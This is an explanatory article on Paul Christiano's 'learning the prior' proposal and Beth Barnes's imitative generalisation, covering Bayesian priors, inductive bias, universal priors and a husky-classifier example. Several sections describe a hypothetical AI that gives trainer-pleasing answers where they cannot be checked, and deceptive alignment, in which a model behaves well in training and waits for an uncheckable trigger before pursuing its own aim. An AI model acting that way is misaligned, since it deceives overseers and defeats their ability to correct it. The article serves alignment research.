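# Learning the prior and imitative generalization: replacing a neural network's inductive bias with knowledge people can judge

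## What is a network's prior, and when does it matter?

Learning the prior is a research proposal in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what people intend. It concerns questions that differ from a neural network's training examples. The network's answers to such questions depend partly on those examples and partly on how engineers built and trained it. The second influence is hard to inspect, and the proposal would replace it with human judgement. The idea comes from Paul Christiano, who ran OpenAI's language model alignment team before moving to the Alignment Research Center (Filan, 2021).

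### Hypotheses and their starting weights

Bayesian inference is the standard mathematical account of learning from evidence. A *hypothesis* is any rule that assigns a probability to each possible observation. The *prior* is the weight a reasoner gives each hypothesis before seeing the data. The *likelihood* of a hypothesis is the probability it assigns to the observed data. The *posterior* is the weight each hypothesis should have after the reasoner sees the data. To calculate it, the reasoner multiplies each hypothesis's prior by its likelihood, then divides by the sum of these products over all hypotheses.

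Suppose a woman moves to a village and wonders how reliable the morning bus is. She has three hypotheses and initially puts most of her weight on the optimistic one, that the bus is late one day in ten. It rains on her first two mornings, and the bus is late both times.

| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood of two late buses in the rain | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late one day in ten | 0.7 | 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 | 0.007 | 0.09 |
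| Late every other day | 0.2 | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | 0.050 | 0.61 |
| Late every other wet day, one dry day in ten | 0.1 | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | 0.025 | 0.30 |

Two mornings were enough to reject the cheerful hypothesis. But "late every other day" still has twice the weight of the weather hypothesis, as it had at the start. The two give the same probabilities on wet days, so no number of wet mornings would change that ratio.

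For the next morning, she should expect a late bus with probability 0.47 if it is wet and 0.34 if it is dry. If she had started with the priors on those two hypotheses swapped (0.1 for "every other day", 0.2 for the weather), her forecast for a wet morning would still be 0.47, but her forecast for a dry one would drop to 0.22. The choice between these priors makes no difference as long as new mornings are wet like the old ones, but it changes her forecast for the first dry morning by about a third.

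### How a network comes to have a prior

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Cold Takes' *Supplement to “Why AI alignment could be hard”* explains that each setting of the parameters gives a different candidate model, and that training searches among these candidates by gradient descent, which adjusts the parameters step by step to reduce the error. Each candidate acts as a hypothesis. Nobody assigns the candidates prior probabilities, but the training data never narrow them down to one, so something else must act as a prior in determining which one training finds.

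Three data points are enough to see this. Let the examples be (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3). The rule y = x fits them perfectly. So does

y = x + k(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3)

for any value of k whatever, since the added term is zero at all three points. Among the examples the rules stay close together: at x = 2.5 the plain rule gives 2.5, and the rule with k = 1 gives 2.125. At x = 10 the plain rule gives 10 and its rival gives 514. Most people would choose k = 0 without a second thought, and they would be right to, but they get that choice from a preference for simple rules which they held before they saw the points.

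A network's counterpart to that preference is its *inductive bias*, meaning whatever in its architecture and training makes it settle on one function rather than another that fits the data equally well. *Notes on Learning the Prior*, an explainer from 2022, treats a network's prior and its inductive bias as essentially the same thing for the purposes of this debate. An inductive bias is only loosely like a Bayesian prior, because a Bayesian keeps some weight on every hypothesis, whereas training ordinarily produces a single function. But in both cases, something other than the data favors one function over others that fit equally well.

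What the something is depends on engineering details. In *Learning the prior* (2020), Christiano listed a few possibilities: training may end at the model with the smallest l2 norm (roughly, the one whose parameters are smallest overall), or at the model that gradient descent reaches most easily, or at the one that best survives dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of the network during training. None of these, he wrote, comes close to the ideal beliefs of a person who had taken in all the data. Rohin Shah, who summarised the post for his Alignment Newsletter, added a reason: the prior of a neural network, or of any other general learning algorithm at the time, does not encode things like causal reasoning or logic. (Whether that still holds for networks that have first trained on an enormous body of human writing is a fair question, and a separate one.)

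Christiano concluded that networks need far more data than they should, which makes training inefficient, and that they can generalise (extend what they learned to new cases) in ways people would not want. He had come to think of the second as a safety problem.

### Random samples and changed distributions

A poor inductive bias does little harm when training and test questions are drawn at random from the same pool, a very common situation that statisticians call *independent and identically distributed*, or iid. Suppose experts answer ten thousand questions picked at random from a pool of a million, and a network trains on those answers and then answers the rest. If the network has picked up an odd habit that causes errors on more than a tiny fraction of the pool, the errors will very likely show up in a random check. For example, if the network is wrong on one question in a hundred, the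 chance that it answers 500 new random questions all correctly is 0.99 to the power 500, or about 0.7 per cent. This calculation does not depend on why the network is wrong, so people can run the check without understanding the network's inductive bias. If they find errors, the experts can answer more questions from the same pool and train the network again.

Random sampling guarantees only the average quality of the answers. A fault that affects one question in ten thousand would go undetected by the same check about 95% of the time. Daniel Kokotajlo raised this in the comments on Christiano's post, and Christiano agreed that random sampling has this limit and that very rare failures need some other remedy.

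This check is not possible when the training cases and the cases of interest don't come from a common pool. Christiano's example has a set D of forecasts from the last few years, with known outcomes, and a set D* of questions about the coming years that matter for planning. The usual method is to fit a network to D and then run it on D*. But nobody can grade the network's answers on a random sample from D*, because the events have not happened yet. In machine learning, a difference between the cases a system trained on and the cases it must handle is called *distribution shift*.

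Suppose that in every election in D, the candidate who spent more money also led the polls and won. A network that has learned to predict that the bigger spender wins and a network that has learned to predict that the poll leader wins get identical scores on D, including on any random portion held out for testing. Then a new law caps campaign spending. The two networks now disagree about elections in D*, and D contains no evidence about which to trust. The woman in the bus example had the same problem on a dry morning, but she could examine her own priors and judge whether they were sensible.

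Researchers sometimes overlook this case. *Prospective Learning* (Future Learning Collective, 2022) complained that research on natural and artificial intelligence generally assumes the future will resemble the past. For example, a learner sees pictures of objects with their names and is then tested on naming more pictures of the same objects.

*Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* (2021), by Beth Barnes, who had worked on the idea with Christiano at OpenAI, starts from a source of shift other than time. People can train a model to answer questions only where they can supply or recognise a good answer, but the questions they most want to ask a very capable model are often ones they can't answer themselves. Here D is the set of questions people can train on, and D* is the rest. Two functions fit D equally well. One gives the best answer the model's knowledge allows, and the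 other gives the answer a human would have given. On D*, the human-like answer may be wrong even though the model has the knowledge to do better, and a supervisor who relies on it may approve a plan with consequences she never learns about. Barnes acknowledged that training can extend a little beyond human knowledge, for instance where people can check an answer by experiment, but thought this unlikely to cover everything a model might have learned.

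### Priors broad enough for anything

One might hope to escape the problem with a prior so broad that it leaves nothing out. Theorists have such an object, the *universal prior*. The classic version gives each sequence of observations the probability that a randomly written program would output it, so every pattern that a computer can generate gets some weight. In general, a prior P is universal if for every other computable prior Q there is a constant c, greater than zero, such that

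P(x) > c·Q(x)

for every possible sequence of data x. However clever Q may be, P never gives the data less than a fixed fraction of the probability that Q gave them. A handy way to read this is to charge each prior a penalty for every observation, equal to the number of times one must halve 1 to get down to the probability the prior gave it. An observation that had a probability of one in 1,024 costs ten of these units, which are called bits. The inequality then means that P's total penalty can exceed Q's by no more than a fixed number of bits, however long the data go on. With enough data the excess becomes negligible, and any two universal priors end up making the same predictions.

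With finite data, the constant c can make the bound too weak to be useful. If c is 1 divided by 2 to the power 1,000, P's total penalty may exceed Q's by 1,000 bits. Averaged over a billion observations, that is negligible, but it is enough for a hundred questions on which Q was nearly certain of the truth and P gave it one chance in a thousand. The inequality does not limit where in the sequence those hundred fall. Worse, the bound on penalties limits mistakes only if the learner sees the true answer to each question before the next, so that it can shift weight away from hypotheses that failed. The learner gets no answers on D*, so a hypothesis that held most of the weight at the end of D keeps it throughout D*, right or wrong. This gap between the theorem and how people want to use it is worrying chiefly because some hypotheses with high weight might contain agents that predict well on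 D for reasons of their own.

### Amplification and debate

Christiano's proposal borrows from two earlier ideas for answering questions too hard for one unaided person. One is *amplification*, which splits a hard question among many copies of a person, or of a model that imitates one. For example, nobody can read a two-thousand-page contract in an afternoon to find out whether it lets the supplier raise its prices. But a person can ask one assistant about each chapter and combine the replies, and an assistant with a long chapter can split it further. If the assistants are models that imitate the person, engineers can train a new model to imitate the whole team, use copies of the new model as assistants, and repeat. A person could still carry out each step. It is unclear whether every hard question can be split this way.

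In *debate*, two models argue for rival answers before a human judge, and training rewards the winner. The judge of the contract case need not read two thousand pages either. One model cites a clause that permits a price rise, the other cites a later clause that cancels it, and the judge reads those two clauses. According to Shah's newsletter, the original paper on debate showed that a judge limited to quick computations can settle any problem in PSPACE if both sides play perfectly. PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with a modest amount of memory but possibly a vast amount of time. Shah cautioned that the theorem does not apply directly, because real models will not play perfectly and people are not reliable algorithms.

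Neither method by itself gives the judge the knowledge a network absorbs from a huge dataset. A claim may rest on a faint regularity across a billion examples, with no single passage to show the judge. Researchers want a way to make such knowledge available to a judge, which is why Filan (2021), in an interview with Barnes, presented imitative generalisation as something that could augment debate.

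### The proposal, its dates and its authors

Christiano published *Learning the prior* on 5 July 2020. In January 2021, Barnes restated a simplified version of the scheme, without amplification, as "imitative generalisation". She described it as "more of a research proposal than an algorithm". According to *Notes on Learning the Prior*, she later said on Filan's podcast that she and her colleagues had nothing in mind that looked as if it would work, though the direction seemed right.

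The scheme begins with a search for Z, a body of readable background knowledge that people find plausible on its face and that would have led them to predict the answers in D if they had taken it as true. People then use the best Z, written Z*, to answer a random sample of the questions in D*. Finally, a network learns to imitate those answers and answers the remaining questions. People therefore use Z* to generalize from D to D*, while the network only has to generalize from a random sample of D* to the rest of it.

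## Why might a network's prior favour hypotheses that contain agents?

A universal prior gives weight to every program that outputs predictions, and some of those programs contain reasoners. One such program might simulate a planet whose inhabitants have become good at guessing the next observation in D. Every good guess raises the program's posterior weight, as it would for an ordinary theory of the data. Anyone who later used the program to answer the questions in D* would be relying on the inhabitants' answers. Alignment researchers call such a hypothesis *malign* because it predicts well by containing an agent with its own aims, and that agent may deliberately predict badly when doing so serves them.

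Christiano argued in *Better priors as a safety problem* that, for realistic data, programs of roughly this kind would rank as the most plausible, even though they sound far-fetched. *Notes on Learning the Prior* takes its account of the scheme's motivation from that essay, a companion to *Learning the prior*.

### Direct and indirect routes into a prior

Ray Solomonoff introduced the classic universal prior in the 1960s, and prediction with it is called *Solomonoff induction*. The prior favours short programs. If programs are strings of zeros and ones, random typing produces any particular string of n characters with probability 2^−n, so each extra character halves a program's weight.

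A person's beliefs can enter a universal prior in two ways. If a simple predictor captures her beliefs, some program of moderate length expresses it, and that program has significant weight from the start. The universal prior also contains programs that each define their own prior over hypotheses and then draw a hypothesis from it. Her beliefs may have far more weight indirectly, through these programs, than they have directly.

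Christiano's example is a terrible programming language in which a program does nothing useful unless its author types every character ten times. The prior based on this language is still universal, because every program has a working version that is ten times as long. Suppose the best theory of some data takes 1,000 characters in a sensible language. Written directly in the terrible one, it takes 10,000. But the program could instead begin with an interpreter, which runs code written in the sensible language. If the interpreter is 200 characters long before the repetition, it takes 2,000 after it. The theory itself then needs no repetition, so it adds only 1,000 characters, for a total of 3,000. This version is 7,000 characters shorter than the direct one, so its weight is 2^7,000 times as large.

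In general, let r be the number of times the language requires each character, L the length of the theory in the sensible language, and I the length of the interpreter in the sensible language. The direct route costs rL and the indirect route costs rI + L. The indirect route is cheaper when

L > rI / (r − 1).

With r = 10 and I = 200, the break-even point is just over 222 characters.

| Length of the theory in the sensible language | Direct cost | Cost through the interpreter |
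|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | 2,100 |
| 222 | 2,220 | 2,222 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 100,000 | 12,000 |

If the outer language wasted only one character in eleven (r = 1.1), the break-even point would be 2,200 characters, and the 1,000-character theory would be shorter written directly (1,100 characters against 1,220). Using an interpreter shortens the total only if the outer language is poor enough, and the data complicated enough, to make up for the interpreter's own length.

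Theorists usually see this arithmetic as good news. The length of the shortest program that prints a given string depends on the choice of programming language (strictly, of universal machine), and how to make that choice is an open problem. But Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter, in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), cite theorems showing that changing the machine changes the length by at most a constant, which in the example is the interpreter's 2,000 characters. The prior based on the bad language predicts almost as well as the one based on the good language because it contains that prior. After enough data, the learner is in effect using a prior that its designers did not choose.

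No interpreter has aims, so nothing so far is dangerous. (Christiano adds that no bright line separates the two routes. A program that states a few laws of motion and then lists starting positions has something of both.)

### From a better language to a reasoner

The next premise is that "draw a random program" is a poor prior even in a good language. An intelligent agent who knew nothing about its particular world could find a better one just by thinking. Christiano's simplest illustration is "I think, therefore I am". A person considers only theories that explain why she exists and in which her choices matter, rather than every program that could produce her experiences. This rules out the overwhelming majority of programs and shifts their weight to the rest, including the true theory. She could also ask which ways of describing a world are natural and which are accidents of a programming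 language, though Christiano admitted that the advantages of such further reasoning are harder to pin down.

An agent with time to think therefore works rather like the interpreter. Suppose a program needs A bits to specify the agent and the place where its predictions come out. The agent's own prior then pays Q bits for the data, and the best direct hypothesis pays N bits. The program with the agent in it has the greater weight when

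A + Q < N.

If A is 300, Q is 4,500 and N is 5,000 (invented figures), the hypothesis containing an agent has 2^200 times the weight. Christiano states the same condition without symbols. An agent must be simple to specify compared with how improbable the data are under the outer prior.

A short program can produce agents without describing them. In an earlier essay, *What does the universal prior actually look like?*, Christiano pointed out that a program can specify simple physical laws and run them for a very long time, after which life may well appear somewhere and spread. Mark Xu restates the reasoning in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*. The program also needs an output channel, a rule for reading predictions out of the simulated universe. In the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules, the channel might be one cell sampled at regular intervals, or whether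 the total number of live cells is odd or even. Christiano guessed that, among programs that do anything interesting, those that work through the inhabitants of a simulated universe hold more than a millionth or a billionth of the weight, which would make A only 20 or 30 bits.

The direct hypothesis for his test case, the stream of bits from a camera attached to an AI system, must specify the laws of physics and then single out one sensor, on one planet, and a way of turning its state into bits. This takes many bits. The inhabitants of the simulated universe can work all this out themselves. They can reason that a universal prior matters to them mainly where someone uses it to make important decisions, estimate what such people would be observing, and send matching sequences through whatever channels they control. The program that simulates them needs extra bits only to account for the chance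 that they try, which adds about 10 bits if one civilisation in a thousand would.

Michael Cohen's *response to what does the universal prior actually look like* disputes the step from reasoning to control. In the usual formal setup, a program's internal universe runs on "work tapes", and the output goes to a separate tape that nothing inside can read, so the inhabitants never learn which of their actions, if any, affect it. Cohen's small example has 80 output instructions with three possible settings each, giving 3^80 combinations, and the inhabitants have no evidence to favour any of them. He also thought it would be irrational for them to lie, because the simulation continues only as long as its output keeps matching the data.

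Christiano replied with a story in which humanity is in the inhabitants' position. People find that physics is suspiciously simple, perhaps a machine with 22 states, and devote a tiny fraction of their resources to the possibility that someone is using their universe to make predictions. They write their sequence into high-energy experiments, giant structures and huge numbers of cameras, and never learn whether it worked. Christiano accepted that they could not identify the real channel, but argued that a rule for reading one particular camera on Earth is also a minute fraction of all possible output rules. The inhabitants can ignore channels they could never influence and cover many of the others at once, so they only need to cover a larger share of the possible rules than that one camera does.

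That seems a fair answer to the objection that the effect is impossible. It doesn't settle how large the effect is, which depends on comparing two very small numbers that neither man had calculated. Cohen also proposed a rival program that makes the inhabitants' inference about important decisions mechanically, without containing any inhabitants. Christiano thought this program would be longer, since describing a universal prior inside itself takes more characters than describing a simple universe. Cohen thought the inhabitants would face the same overhead.

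### Answers that look right

Christiano had two separate worries about what could go wrong if the best hypothesis contains an agent. One of them, which he set out in *Inaccessible information*, does not require a simulated universe.

Trainers can check a model's predictions of what Alice will say next against what she says. To predict well, the model may have built up a detailed picture of what she is thinking, but nobody can check its claims about her thoughts. Christiano counted a fact as *accessible* if people can check it, given other accessible facts. He also counted a fact as accessible if the simplest model that provides some other accessible fact would provide it too. For instance, a model that learns to predict tomorrow might also predict next month, though he was unsure how far this extends. Everything else is *inaccessible*. What a bank statement shows is accessible, but how much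 money the customer really has may not be. Similarly, how senators vote is accessible, but the private agreements that explain their votes may not be.

Imagine that engineers have a model M with all this knowledge and want it to answer questions of both kinds. They reward correct answers where they can check, and plausible, consistent answers where they can't. Two policies then do well:

- The honest one, which Christiano called M*, puts M's picture of Alice into words. For that it needs extra machinery, because M's internal representation did not develop as a description for people to read.
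- The other, which he labelled BAD, replaces every question with a different one: which answer will make the person training me happiest? M can already answer that, because what pleases a trainer is accessible.

BAD may be the simpler policy, since it needs only a description of the substitution. If the substitution took 300 bits and the translation machinery 5,000 (again invented figures), a prior based on length would favour BAD by a factor of 2^4,700. Training data would not correct this, because BAD answers truthfully wherever people can check. Where they can't, it does at least as well as M*, and better when the truth looks slightly wrong to a person.

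Christiano saw ways this reasoning might fail. A model that understands little about its trainers could not carry out BAD well, although he did not want safety to depend on a capable model staying ignorant. BAD also requires working out the truth and then deciding what to say, so it takes more computation than honesty. But engineers cannot select the model that computes least without giving up performance. *Notes on Learning the Prior* attributes the problem partly to the training objective, since nobody knows how to reward accuracy on questions that nobody can check, and partly to an inductive bias towards the simpler policy.

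BAD would be harmful even if it never pursued anything beyond approval. Christiano compares it to a company that judges every decision by tests on easily measured quantities, and so would use up things it could not measure, such as maintainable code, goodwill and the ability to hire. If people can get help only with accessible goals, they neglect much of what they care about, while other AI systems may freely use inaccessible knowledge to pursue goals that are easy to specify. A system that learned to collect reward over the next fifty minutes might go on to seek it over the next fifty years. Christiano thinks the condition for danger is easier to meet than the condition for human flourishing, because danger requires only that some long-term goal be accessible, whereas flourishing requires one particular quantity to be.

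### Good predictions with an ulterior motive

The other worry is that the agent may be treacherous. An agent with almost any long-term aim, even one unrelated to prediction, has a reason to predict well while its predictions affect whether people keep and trust it. It loses that reason once nobody can check its answers.

Evan Hubinger, a co-author of the main paper on learned systems that pursue their own objectives, gave an example on Filan's podcast, AXRP. Engineers train a model on small mazes with a green arrow at the exit. It may learn to head for the exit or for the arrow, and its behaviour won't show which until someone puts the arrow in the middle of a larger maze. Suppose the model wants the arrow and also understands that training will change it if it goes there. It will head for the exit during training and wait to pursue the arrow later. Hubinger and his co-authors call this *deceptive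 alignment*. Using an idea from Christiano, he suggested that such a model might wait until it sees the factors of a particular huge number that nobody yet has the computing power to factorise. The trainers can't produce those factors to test the model, but the model could easily check them.

More data from D would not separate the deceptive hypothesis from the sincere one, just as wet mornings did not separate the two bus hypotheses. Many deceptive hypotheses could also together outweigh the sincere one. Suppose each takes 5 more bits to specify because it reaches its predictions through an ulterior motive. Each then has 1/32 of the sincere hypothesis's weight. But if 1,024 different aims would each lead to good predictions, the deceptive hypotheses together have 32 times its weight. These figures are only illustrative, and they would be quite different if most aims took many bits to specify.

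### Why a better outer prior would last

Engineers could try to detect such agents or remove their opportunities. Christiano had considered many approaches that accept the wrong prior and work around its consequences, but by 2020 he was more excited about correcting the prior itself. A sub-agent gains weight because its prior is better than the original system's, so giving the original system the right prior removes that advantage.

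In the interpreter example, if the outer language needs no repetition, r is 1, and the theory takes L bits to state directly and L + 200 through the interpreter, so the direct version is always shorter. Likewise, an agent whose prior is no better than the outer one still takes A bits to specify and saves none. The program that contains it then starts with 2^−A times the weight of the direct hypothesis and does not catch up. That is why Christiano regarded performance as a route to safety. He thought that a system using a worse method than one it could learn is unstable, because training keeps pushing it towards the better method, and its designers have to resist that pressure for as long as it learns.

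Christiano didn't require the outer prior to be perfect, only good enough that the agent's saving, N − Q, stays below A. But if agents are so simple to specify that A is only 20 or 30 bits, the outer prior can lose no more than that, in total over the whole of D, to the best prior an agent could devise. Over a billion examples, that is a tiny fraction of a bit per example. A network is a stack of approximations with limited computing power, so Christiano asked only that it should not be able to learn a new prior that predictably outperforms the outer one.

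This remedy faces two basic doubts. "Right" here means right by the standards people would endorse, and those standards may themselves give much weight to the idea that the world is a simulation. Rohin Shah also suspected that techniques for stopping networks from acquiring unwanted objectives might fix unsafe priors too. Engineers might then never need to build a human-like prior, which looks much harder than ordinary training.

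### From Solomonoff induction to gradient descent

Most of the argument so far concerns Solomonoff induction, an idealised learner that nobody can build. *Learning Universal Predictors* notes that it is incomputable and that researchers work with approximations. Christiano thought his points applied equally well to deep networks because they too can represent a very broad class of hypotheses. This is the weakest step in the argument, and there are two good reasons to doubt it.

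Solomonoff's prior penalises a program's length but not its running time, so a short program may simulate a universe for billions of years without further penalty. A network that performs a fixed number of operations per answer cannot do that. Schmidhuber (2002) objected that Solomonoff's prior gives high probability to data that are extremely hard to compute, and proposed the *speed prior*, which is based on the fastest way of computing the data. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* considers a penalty on computation as a possible defence against hypotheses that contain agents. Predicting one human in a box should not require simulating aliens, so the penalty would count against a hypothesis that surrounds the human with a large unseen world. The paper concludes, however, that the speed prior itself probably would not work.

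The speed prior's penalty on running time may be too small to exclude simulated universes. In a common version, each doubling of the running time adds one bit to the penalty, so a program that runs 10^30 times as long is penalised only about 100 bits more. A stricter limit would exclude simulated universes but not reasoning. A fast approximate model of physics is a long program, so a prior that trades length against speed gives it little weight. A short program that does science could derive the same model and then use it. Defenders of the argument therefore expect programs that reason in order to predict to dominate the speed prior as well. This version of the argument requires an agent that plans, but no alien civilisation.

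The other reason is that gradient descent searches locally, moving from one setting of the parameters to a neighbouring one, while Solomonoff induction compares all programs at once, however different they are. In the language example, the 2,000-character interpreter is useless until it is nearly complete, so a search that changed a few characters at a time and kept only improvements would probably never find it. The same might be true of a planner with long-term aims and an understanding of its own training, since each part would have to improve performance before the rest were in place.

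Hubinger replied that search, meaning considering options and choosing among them by some criterion, is a relatively simple procedure that generalises well and can compress a very complicated policy. If the inductive bias favours simplicity, it may favour models that search. Evolution, which also proceeds by small changes, produced planners, though he warned against relying on that comparison because humans are not machine learning models. He also cited RL², an OpenAI system that trained on many different tasks and learned to work out each new one as it went along. RL² is evidence that gradient descent can build a learner inside a network, but it isn't evidence about the learner's aims, and its training was deliberately designed to require fast adaptation.

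On AXRP in 2021, Hubinger guessed that most systems then in training did not search internally for ways to meet an objective. He thought that even OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2 at a professional level and looked as if it wanted to win, was probably more a collection of heuristics. But he stressed that nobody could inspect networks well enough to know. Behaviour in training cannot settle the question, because a model that searches and one that relies on heuristics may act identically there.

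The worry about answers that merely look right survives these objections better than the worry about treachery. BAD requires a good model of the people asking the questions, which training on human judgements strongly encourages, and it needs no long-term goals. Treachery requires a planner with a lasting objective that differs from the intended one, and enough understanding of training to wait before acting on it. In *Better priors as a safety problem*, Christiano called it unclear how serious either problem would be in practice, though he saw both as huge obstacles in theory and thought there was a reasonable chance that they would cause real trouble. He thought the search for a better prior was worthwhile in any case, because he did not want a solution to alignment to depend on unknown facts about what future networks will be like.

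## How does learning the prior work, step by step?

Christiano built up to the full scheme from two easier cases, in which people can still learn everything they need from D themselves.

### Forecasts without any Z

Suppose D holds the records of 50 past elections and D* lists 20 upcoming ones. An analyst can forecast the 20 without machine learning, by reading the records and applying what she learns. If the upcoming elections follow a spending cap like the one in the earlier example, she can't tell from the records whether to go by money or by polls. She goes by the polls because she already believes that they measure how people intend to vote, while money matters mostly by changing their minds.

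If D* lists 100,000 local races, she can still read the records, but she can't forecast every race. Christiano suggests paying people to forecast many races picked at random from D*, training a network f to predict what they would forecast, and using f for the rest. This also works if D is large but each question depends on only a small part of it, which a person can look up. People still use their own beliefs to get from past elections to forecasts of coming ones, and the network only extends those forecasts to the other races in D*.

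A reader of Christiano's post asked whether the method just moves the problem to another network, since the network that predicts people's forecasts has its own strange inductive bias. Christiano replied that people can draw as many samples from D* as they want, all from the same pool, and that networks do fine in that setting.

### The full scheme

Neither case covers a D with a billion examples, which is too long for a person to learn from by reading. Christiano proposes that people judge how plausible a candidate Z is and what it implies about one example at a time, while machines combine those judgements over all of D and compare the totals for many candidates.

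In the forecasting case, Z might contain a few explicit models for extending trends, some background assumptions, and guesses at a wide range of quantities. Its score is

score(Z) = log Prior(Z) + Σ log f(y | x, Z),

where the sum runs over every question x in D with its true answer y. Prior(Z) is how plausible people find Z before looking at D, and f(y | x, Z) is the probability that a person who took Z as true would give to the answer y. With logarithms to base 2, every term is minus a cost in bits, as in the penalties for predictors earlier. A Z does badly if people find it far-fetched, and also if people who rely on it are often surprised by the true answers. Z* is the candidate with the highest score.

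The procedure in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* runs as follows:

1. People judge how plausible various candidates are, and a network learns to predict their judgements. Its output serves as log Prior(Z).
2. People take a candidate as true and judge how likely an answer y is to a question x from D. The network f learns to predict these judgements.
3. A search program looks for the candidate with the highest score and consults the two networks instead of asking people each time.
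4. As the search reaches new candidates, people judge some of those too, and both networks train on the new judgements.
5. People take Z* as true and answer a random sample of the questions in D*.
6. A network learns to predict these answers, and then answers the remaining questions in D*.

The networks in steps 1 and 2 save human labor. Without them, people would have to make 10^12 judgements to score a thousand candidates on a billion examples. At a minute each, that is about 1.9 million years of work.

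Step 4 is needed because the candidates change as the search proceeds. A network trained only on people's opinions of early candidates would face its own distribution shift when it judged later ones. Christiano noted that f has to be right only about values of Z close to the current one, not every possible Z. He and Barnes both suggested that people might propose candidates, or small changes to the current one, and that a network might learn to make similar proposals.

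Christiano's own version has a single f, which trains throughout on the current Z paired with questions from both D and D*. By the time the search ends, f can already answer questions in D*. Barnes separated the networks for D and D* on paper, although she expected them to share most of their parameters in practice. The separation makes it easier to see that each network works only on cases from the pool it trained on:

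| What the network imitates | Cases that people judge | Cases that the network handles alone |
|---|---|---|
| Judgements of how plausible Z is | A sample of the candidates the search is now considering | The other candidates it is now considering |
| Answers to questions in D, taking Z as true | A random sample of D, paired with those candidates | The rest of D, paired with those candidates |
| Answers to questions in D*, taking Z* as true | A random sample of D* | The rest of D* |

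People, rather than a network, generalize from D to D*. They do this partly by judging which candidates are plausible and partly by working out what Z* implies about an unfamiliar question. The last network still has its ordinary inductive bias, as *Notes on Learning the Prior* points out, but uses it only to interpolate between human answers to a random sample of questions.

### Huskies on snow

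Barnes's example is a classifier for dog breeds. The labellers know what dogs are but can't tell the breeds apart, and they have no reference books, only a set D of labelled photographs. Every husky in D is standing on snow, but some huskies in D*, which has no labels, are on grass. Here Z is a guidebook with an entry for each breed.

Take two guidebooks that are identical except for the husky entry. One describes a husky as a large, fluffy dog that looks rather like a wolf. According to the other, a husky is any picture with a lot of snow in it. Suppose D has 20 huskies, and no other breed in D appears on snow. A labeller who follows either entry gives the label "husky" a probability of 0.9 for each of the 20 photographs. Both guidebooks do equally well on the other breeds, so those photographs add the same amount to both scores and the table can leave them out. Before seeing any photographs,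 people give the wolf entry a prior of 0.01 and the snow entry a prior of 0.000001. (All these figures are invented.)

| Husky entry | log Prior(Z) | 20 photographs at 0.9 each | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large, fluffy, wolf-like dog | −6.64 | −3.04 | −9.68 |
| Picture with a lot of snow | −19.93 | −3.04 | −22.97 |

The wolf entry scores 13.29 bits better, which is a factor of 10,000. This is the ratio of the two priors, because the photographs fit both entries equally well.

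The labellers then receive the winning guidebook and a random sample of photographs from D*. For a photograph of a husky on grass, a labeller who reads the wolf entry again gives "husky" a probability of 0.9. With the snow entry, she would have found no snow and given it perhaps 0.02. The final network trains on answers like her 0.9, and its training sample contains huskies on grass in the same proportion as D*.

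If the two priors were swapped, the same 20 photographs would select the snow entry by the same 13.29 bits, and the husky on grass would get 0.02. Barnes worries that in ordinary training, a network's inductive bias probably doesn't favour the wolf rule over a rule about white pixels in the bottom half of the image.

A classifier that took snow for a sign of a husky would be easy to fix without the scheme. Barnes says anyone who really had this task would give the labellers a guide to dog breeds, or let them study D and make their own notes. The scheme is meant for cases where the pattern is too complicated for people to infer from a few examples. It also assumes that networks are good enough to imitate human judgement on familiar kinds of cases. With weaker networks, the answers on D* would reflect a mixture of human and machine abilities.

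One commenter on Barnes's post doubted that the human prior deserves so much trust, because people are bad at assigning prior probabilities even to simple statements. The commenter called this the main reason we need science. The answer in the thread was that science works mainly by collecting data and measuring how well theories fit, which the scheme does too. Scientists still need a prior, since infinitely many theories fit any set of results and they prefer the simple and elegant ones. And if people, with enough help, came to think that a network's prior was better than their own, they could adopt it. This answer seems right, but it shows only that people have no better prior to turn to. The best available prior may still not be good enough.

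### The match with Bayesian updating

The score is Bayes's rule in logarithms. If people could read all of D, their posterior for Z would be

P(Z | D) = Prior(Z) × P(D | Z) / P(D).

The denominator P(D) is the same for every Z, so it doesn't affect which Z is most probable. If the examples are independent once Z is known, P(D | Z) is the product of P(y | x, Z) over all the examples. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, which gives the score. In the husky example, prior times likelihood is 0.01 × 0.9^20, or about 0.0012, for the wolf entry, and 10,000 times less for the snow entry.

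The examples may not be independent. If the 20 photographs all show the same dog on the same afternoon, they are closer to one piece of evidence than to 20, but the sum still counts them as 20. A guidebook that suited that one dog would then get too much credit. To prevent this, people would have to mention such connections in Z, or the engineers would have to remove the duplicates.

Another commenter asked why anyone should learn the prior and the likelihood separately instead of asking people directly for the posterior, meaning a description of the task. But people can state their posterior only after updating on D, and the scheme is for cases where D is too large for that. They can still judge how plausible a guidebook is and how well it fits one photograph. Machines can multiply a billion such judgements together to estimate the posterior people would have reached if they could have taken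 in all of D.

Christiano also connected the scheme to the universal prior. A person (or a person with many assistants) acts as the programming language, and Z is the program, which makes predictions when the person interprets it. The network f is a fast approximation of this interpreter, which would be far too slow to run. In the language example above, a poor outer language gives an advantage to any program that first builds a better one. Christiano hoped to start with a language that can express human concepts briefly, so that the search would find hypotheses that use those concepts.

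### One best hypothesis or a distribution

So far each Z has been a single hypothesis, and the search has kept only the best one, which statisticians call the *maximum a posteriori* (MAP) estimate. The search discards every other hypothesis, including some that may together be more probable than the one it keeps.

Suppose that all 20 huskies in D have blue eyes, and that three entries remain in contention. One describes a wolf-like dog and doesn't mention eyes. It has a posterior weight of 0.4. The other two require blue eyes and differ only in some further detail, and each has a weight of 0.3. A labeller then meets a wolf-like dog with brown eyes. She would give "husky" 0.9 under the entry that ignores eye colour and 0.1 under the other two. Someone who kept only the best entry would answer 0.9. A Bayesian would average over all three and answer 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.42. (Some real huskies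 do have brown eyes, but nobody could know that from D.)

Christiano wanted Z to be able to include this kind of uncertainty. In his example of an epidemic, Z might describe R0, the average number of people one infected person infects, as equally likely to be anywhere between 2 and 3. A person who relied on this Z would give forecasts that allowed for the whole range. Barnes confirmed to Filan that the method should produce the best distribution over hypotheses, not a MAP estimate.

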